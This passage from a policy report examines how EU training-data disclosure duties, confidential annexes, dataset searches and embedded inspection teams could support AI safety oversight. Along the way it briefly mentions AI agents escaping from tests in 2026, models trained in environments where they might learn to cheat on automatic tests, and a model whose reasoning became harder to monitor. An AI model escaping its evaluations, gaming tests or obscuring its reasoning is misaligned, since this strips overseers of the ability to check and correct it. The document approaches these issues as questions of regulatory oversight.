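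The Garante then set conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, gave people in Europe a form to object to this, and began asking Italian users to confirm their age. The service came back at the end of April, less than a month after the block. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had used personal data for training without first establishing a legal basis. OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025.

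The Garante's intervention is good evidence that a duty about data can give a regulator early influence over an AI developer. In April 2023 the AI Act was still a draft, and no official in Europe had a comparable power over a model's safety. The Garante used its influence again in January 2025, when it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered a block within days.

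The age check comes closest to turning a data duty into a safety measure, because it was meant to keep children away from unsuitable answers. But the Garante did not go on to examine whether ChatGPT could help someone make a weapon, and data protection law would have given it little reason to. The Garante's influence came from its power to stop a popular service quickly. The AI Office has direct safety powers that the Garante lacked, so it has less need to use data duties to address safety.

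### What the AI Office has and lacks

Congress had to pass a new law before anyone could inspect auditors. The AI Office can already demand information and evaluate models, so it is well ahead of where the SEC was in 1934. But it still has to use those powers, and a regulator can start checking and then stop, as the FDA did with its random tests.

A scandal can push a regulator further, but the remedy depends on what people blame. Investors lost money at Enron because the accounts were misleading, so Congress sent inspectors to audit firms. The nearest equivalent so far is the escape of AI agents from tests in 2026, which nobody has blamed on a false training summary. The case for data inspection would be much stronger if a model learned something dangerous from a dataset its developer had hidden.

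Someone outside the regulator also has to care whether the disclosure is true. Shareholders care about accounts, but a shopper will never notice that a cereal has too little vitamin A. Authors and publishers have a reason to read training summaries, but they look for their own works and are unlikely to report that a virology collection is missing. Rival developers might complain if a competitor secretly trained on their models' output. American food companies can sue each other over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues count the juice maker POM Wonderful's case against Coca-Cola as a success, but POM won only the right to sue, and a jury later decided for Coca-Cola.

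The AI Office is less able than most of these regulators to check disclosures by independent measurement. A laboratory can measure the iron in a cereal, and air monitors can show that a factory misreported its emissions. Officials can similarly test an AI model for dangerous knowledge, but to check a list of its training data they need the developer's records, just as audit inspectors need an auditor's working papers.

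Funding determined what happened to the nutrition tests. Fees from listed companies pay for most of the inspection of auditors, and the largest platforms pay a yearly fee towards their own supervision under the DSA. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers, so the AI Office has to compete for staff within the Commission's general budget.

The remaining advantage is control over access to a market. Chinese authorities refused to let the American board inspect auditors in China until Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. The board got full access in 2022. The Commission can also keep a model off the EU market, though probably not just because its training data summary lacks detail.

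### Other cases could point elsewhere

Five cases are too few to establish general rules, especially when there are more possible explanations than cases. These five are also well known partly because of their scandals, fines or failures, while a disclosure duty that became a routine inspection might attract little attention. The American cases come from a different legal system, and those agencies had decades to change, whereas the AI Office has had its powers for four months. It is also hard to infer a regulator's motives from the order of events, so "lack of resources" may partly be an excuse for a choice the FDA would have made anyway.

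American drug law, which is not among the five, supports the foothold argument better than any of them. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly banned false labels and did not require companies to show that a drug was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. FDA inspectors seized it across the country on the ground that the label was false, since "elixir" implied alcohol and it contained none. The following year Congress required evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale and authorised factory inspections.

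A labelling rule had let officials act against a dangerous product when they had no safety rule to use. The AI Office could conceivably be in the same position if the developer of an open-weight model below the systemic-risk threshold published a false summary. But the drug case also shows how much this route depends on luck. According to the government's own report on the deaths, officials could not have charged the company with breaking the law if it had called the medicine a "solution".

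## What changes would make data duties more useful for safety, and at what cost?

The most useful change would be to add a few precise safety questions to the confidential record that most developers already keep for the AI Office. For developers that have signed the Code of Practice, this would only require revising the Code. Open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from the record requirement, so covering them would take a new law or a better public template. For frontier models, the same questions fit better under the direct safety duties.

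### A confidential annex with safety fields

A confidential annex to the public training summary could give officials the safety information that the public version leaves out. The annex is an inference from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which sets out what developers could tell outside evaluators. At the lowest level, a developer would list:

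- the topics and sources it excluded from training;
- the dual-use topics it included, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses;
- the areas it covered in fine-tuning and safety training.

A fuller disclosure would add the split between real and synthetic data, the filtering criteria, and how the developer generated its synthetic data and checked that it was safe. A field on the environments used for reinforcement learning is a further inference. The invented company Fernhill might fill in such an annex like this:

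| Field | Fernhill's answer | What the AI Office could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of hazardous content | None for biology; the data includes 20 billion tokens of biology papers | Ask for the results of biosecurity tests first |
| Sources of synthetic data | 14% of all tokens, from an unreleased model with the same base model as Fernhill-1 | Ask how the unreleased model did on safety tests |
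| Training environments | 10,000 programming tasks, 1,500 of them on hacking; the score depends on automatic tests | Test the model for hacking skills and for cheating on tests |

Article 53(1)(d) requires only a public document, so the AI Office probably could not make a confidential annex to it binding. The duty to keep technical documentation is a firmer basis for confidential disclosure. Annex XI, which lists what that documentation must contain, already covers data curation, training methods and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. A revised Code could add these fields to the Model Documentation Form. To bind companies that have not signed the Code, the Commission could amend Annex XI by a delegated act, which it adopts itself unless Parliament or the member states object.

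A serious objection is that developers would give answers that are true but useless. Shen and colleagues describe how a duty to disclose sesame, an allergen, led companies to list it on more foods, because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting. Fernhill could similarly write that all its datasets "may contain dual-use material". A statement that it filtered its data would not prove much either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists reasons why filtering is harder than it looks, including cost, classification errors and the many languages of internet text.

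The Commission can hardly fine a company for an overcautious warning, but it can fine one for a false number. It should therefore ask for numbers, such as how many documents the filter removed and how many hazardous ones it missed in a hand-checked sample in each major language.

The need for secrecy is a weaker objection when the document is confidential. *Expanding External Access* suggests that companies redact details evaluators do not need and restrict the most dangerous reports to evaluators with strong security. Some developers already publish part of this information. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that the final model learned from two "teacher" models, one trained for capabilities and the other for safety.

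### A better public template

For exempt open-weight models, the AI Office could improve the public template without changing the law. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central website for all summaries, with an online form that guides providers through the fields. They also want more structured questions and a field that links a modified model to the summary of its base model. If officials found that a base model had learned something dangerous from its data, these links would help them find the models built on it.

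These changes would make summaries easier to find and compare, but would add little information about safety. The AI Office could also add a public question about whether the developer filtered out lawful but hazardous material. This is another inference, and its drawback is that an attacker could use a public "no" to choose which model to download. But attackers can also test open-weight models directly, and officials and independent researchers could use the same answer to decide which models to examine first.

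### Searches and samples

A regulator that could search a developer's training data, or read samples from it, would depend much less on what the developer chose to write. *Expanding External Access* includes "controlled querying of datasets" in the fuller level of disclosure it describes for evaluators. Shen and colleagues explain which policy goals need this kind of access but do not propose it for safety inspections. The proposal to give the AI Office a standing right to run such searches is therefore an inference from both papers.

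The AI Office can already request a search or a sample under Article 91 if it can show the need. Signatories could agree to a standing right to make such requests in a revised Code, but extending it to every provider would require new law. The Commission would also have to revise its explanatory notice, which rules out checks for specific content when officials supervise summaries.

Deciding what counts as a match is technically difficult. A phrase search misses paraphrases and translations, which is a serious problem for an author looking for one book but less so for an official looking for material on a subject, who can use a classifier instead.

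Suppose Fernhill's data consists of 12 billion documents, including 20 million biology papers. A classifier that flags 90% of the biology papers and 1% of everything else would flag 18 million papers and about 120 million other documents. An official who read 100 randomly chosen flagged documents would find about 13 biology papers, but would probably find none in 100 documents chosen at random from the whole dataset.

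### The decisions behind a dataset

Orr wants developers to disclose how and why they built a dataset as well as what is in it. Outsiders do not know, for example, how the big companies' crawlers choose which pages to collect. Orr cites research showing that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr focuses on accountability for harms such as discrimination and lost digital rights, so applying the idea to dangerous capabilities is an inference.

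Officials could learn more from Fernhill's reasons for choosing its training data than from the data's contents. The company might have collected its biology papers because they were free, or because it had found in an experiment that they improved the model's answers about viruses. Only the second reason would show that Fernhill knew it was strengthening a sensitive skill. Officials could then ask whether anyone had considered the risk.

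Annex XI already requires developers to document their key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", so the AI Office could get these explanations through a revised form. Publishing them would probably require a new law, because the public summary covers only the content used for training.

Orr's own account of how companies document datasets is the best argument against relying on such explanations, because it describes improvised work that the documentation later makes look orderly. Requiring companies to give reasons on a form could produce more documentation of this kind. Officials could reduce this problem by asking for notes and test results from the time of a few important decisions, such as the choice between two data mixtures.

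### A public list of safety choices

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public taxonomy, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where a company must make a judgement that science alone cannot settle. Each provider would place its own decisions in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind them, but would not have to decide in any particular way.

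In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model sometimes refused to do a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether the model was capable of the task. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, so the results were more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible, but notes that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a purely technical decision. Another example is OpenAI's decision to release the model even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and to rely mainly on the model's underlying alignment.

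None of Martino Lena's examples concerns training data, but the list could include choices about it. A developer that deletes every document with suspicious terms loses more harmless biology text than one that has a classifier check those documents first, but it probably also misses fewer harmful documents. Balancing the two errors is partly a question of values.

The proposal would not set a minimum standard, so a company could make a reckless choice as long as it explained it clearly. Martino Lena replies that fixed standards may be the wrong goal when the technology changes so fast, and that comparable records would show which companies are consistent outliers. If nine developers filtered out hazardous biology and a tenth did not, the AI Office would know which one to question first, though it would still need its other powers to change anything.

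### EU teams inside laboratories

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the experts could join the development and testing of the most advanced models, assess risks, and slow or stop the development of models they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

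Such a team could examine things that no training summary covers, including unfinished models and the security of test environments. It could presumably examine the training data too, although the proposal does not depend on any data duty. A power to stop development would almost certainly need new law, because it is disputed whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

Companies worry most about their secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that reviewers working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. The companies and reviewers discussed having laboratory staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. The ban seems reasonable and would be easier to apply to public officials than to consultants, who need several clients. Constant supervision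 would make it harder for staff to speak freely to the reviewers.

Neither measure solves the problem that most leading laboratories are in the United States, where an EU team could not work without the consent of the company and probably of the American government. Anthropic has accepted an embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, and OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, so consent is possible. But a company may be much less willing to admit officials who can stop its work. Tanács wants the EU to start negotiations on an international agreement, which would be a more secure basis for access but could take years.

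### What each proposal would need

| Proposal | Origin | Legal step | Would it cover exempt open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential safety fields | Inference from *Expanding External Access* | Revised Code, or a delegated act to bind non-signatories | No, unless legislators narrow the exemption |
| Central website and structured template | Blankvoort and colleagues | Revised template | Yes |
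| Public question about hazardous content | Inference | Revised template, open to legal challenge | Yes |
| Standing right to searches and samples | Inference from *Expanding External Access* and Shen and colleagues | New law, or a voluntary commitment in the Code | Yes, if the law included them |
| Reasons behind data decisions | Orr; the safety use is an inference | Revised form for officials, new law for the public | No |
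| Taxonomy of safety choices | Martino Lena; the data entries are an inference | Revised Code | Only if their developers signed and the relevant chapter applied to them |
| EU teams inside laboratories | Hungary | New law, and an agreement with other countries | Unlikely |

### Stretching a duty beyond its purpose

If the AI Office put safety questions in the public summary, a provider could argue that the Office had no power to ask them. Recital 107 connects the summary to people who want to exercise their rights, and a biosecurity filter has little to do with that. In the Office's favor, the AI Act as a whole aims to protect health and safety, and the Commission expects researchers to use summaries to study the risks of training data. A provider fined for leaving the safety questions blank could challenge them in court. Even if the court removed only those questions, rightsholders might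 spend years with a template of uncertain legal status.

This is a good reason to leave the public summary mostly as it is and add safety questions to the documentation duty instead. The argument about purpose would be much weaker there, because the documentation duty is not a copyright duty and Annex XI already covers how a developer trained its model. This option is not available for open-weight models that are exempt from the documentation duty.

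### Fewer records, or fewer models

Detailed questions could also encourage developers to know less about their own data. A note explaining why a company chose a dataset could help the AI Office, but also an author suing the company in an American court. Orr observes that copyright lawsuits have already made opacity advantageous for developers. If the law requires a company to report only what it knows, its lawyers may advise it to write down very little.

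A duty to keep records would close this loophole but create another problem. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers keep copies made for text and data mining only for as long as that purpose requires. A duty to store the whole training set for ten years, in case officials wanted to inspect it, might conflict with this limit and with data protection law. Legislators could write an exception, but it would be cheaper to require developers to keep logs, filtering code and digital fingerprints of the files. These would preserve much of the evidence without storing another copy of the copyrighted books.

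The other danger is that developers keep models out of the EU. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Euronews' *Adatvédelmi szabályok lassítják az LLM-ek európai bevezetését* (2026) reports on a study finding that data protection rules slow the introduction of language models in Europe. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, describes guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for Europe and a European alternative as extremely expensive.

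This evidence does not easily apply to a longer disclosure form. Data protection rules can stop a company from using some data, whereas a confidential safety field only takes some staff time and carries a small risk of leaks. A standing right to search the data would be a bigger deterrent. If a developer withheld an open-weight model from Europe, people there could probably still download the weights, but the AI Office would have a weaker claim over the developer.

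### Whose files officials read

Third, checking more disclosures would take staff time. Suppose 200 small providers have to produce little more than a summary and a copyright policy, and one official needs four weeks to check each provider thoroughly. That is 800 weeks of work, enough to occupy about 18 people for a year, or half of the 36-person unit that The Next Web described in July 2026. Those people would not be examining the few models most likely to cause a disaster.

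The central website that Blankvoort and colleagues propose would make this more manageable. If software compared the summaries and an official spent half a day on each, the first round would take 100 working days. Thorough checks of the ten most worrying models would add 40 weeks, so one person could do all the work in less than a year and a half. This assumes that the summaries contain information software can use to identify worrying models, which is the main argument for adding a question about hazardous content.

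The changes would burden small providers too. Shen and colleagues warn against overburdening small companies without getting real change from large ones. A university that already publishes its datasets could easily answer a few more questions but would struggle to run a search service for officials.

### Data duties or stronger safety duties?

The alternative is to strengthen the direct safety duties, which already cover some training data. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's examples of data to filter out, which include material that might teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning. A revised safety chapter could require signatories to add the filtering results, the sources of synthetic data and the training environments to the reports they already send the AI Office on each model. Officials would get the same information as from the confidential annex, but with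 a clear safety purpose. The change would also cover xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

This approach has more political support. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). No comparable group of governments has asked for more detailed training summaries.

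For closed frontier models, stronger safety duties are clearly the better choice. Tests show what a model can do regardless of whether its skills came from a dataset, practice or another model, and the data fields help officials decide which tests to run. Stronger safety duties are also the better choice for open-weight frontier models, but more of the safety work has to happen before release because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

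Data duties fit internal-only models especially poorly, because a company normally owes no public summary until a model reaches the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting on such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance instead, with some of this going into the private reports that the EU Code requires.

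A few extra fields in the documentation form are probably enough for closed models below the threshold. Applying all of Article 55 to them would make many small developers assess catastrophic risks that their models are unlikely to pose.

Better data duties make the most sense for open-weight models below the threshold. Officials can test these models without permission, but there may be too many to test them all thoroughly, and a short question about hazardous data would help officials choose which to focus on. Some specialised models, perhaps including one trained mainly on virus genomes, are too narrow to count as general-purpose, so neither a better summary nor a stronger Article 55 would cover them. Covering them would require a new rule for anyone who trains a model on certain dangerous kinds of data, whatever the model's size.
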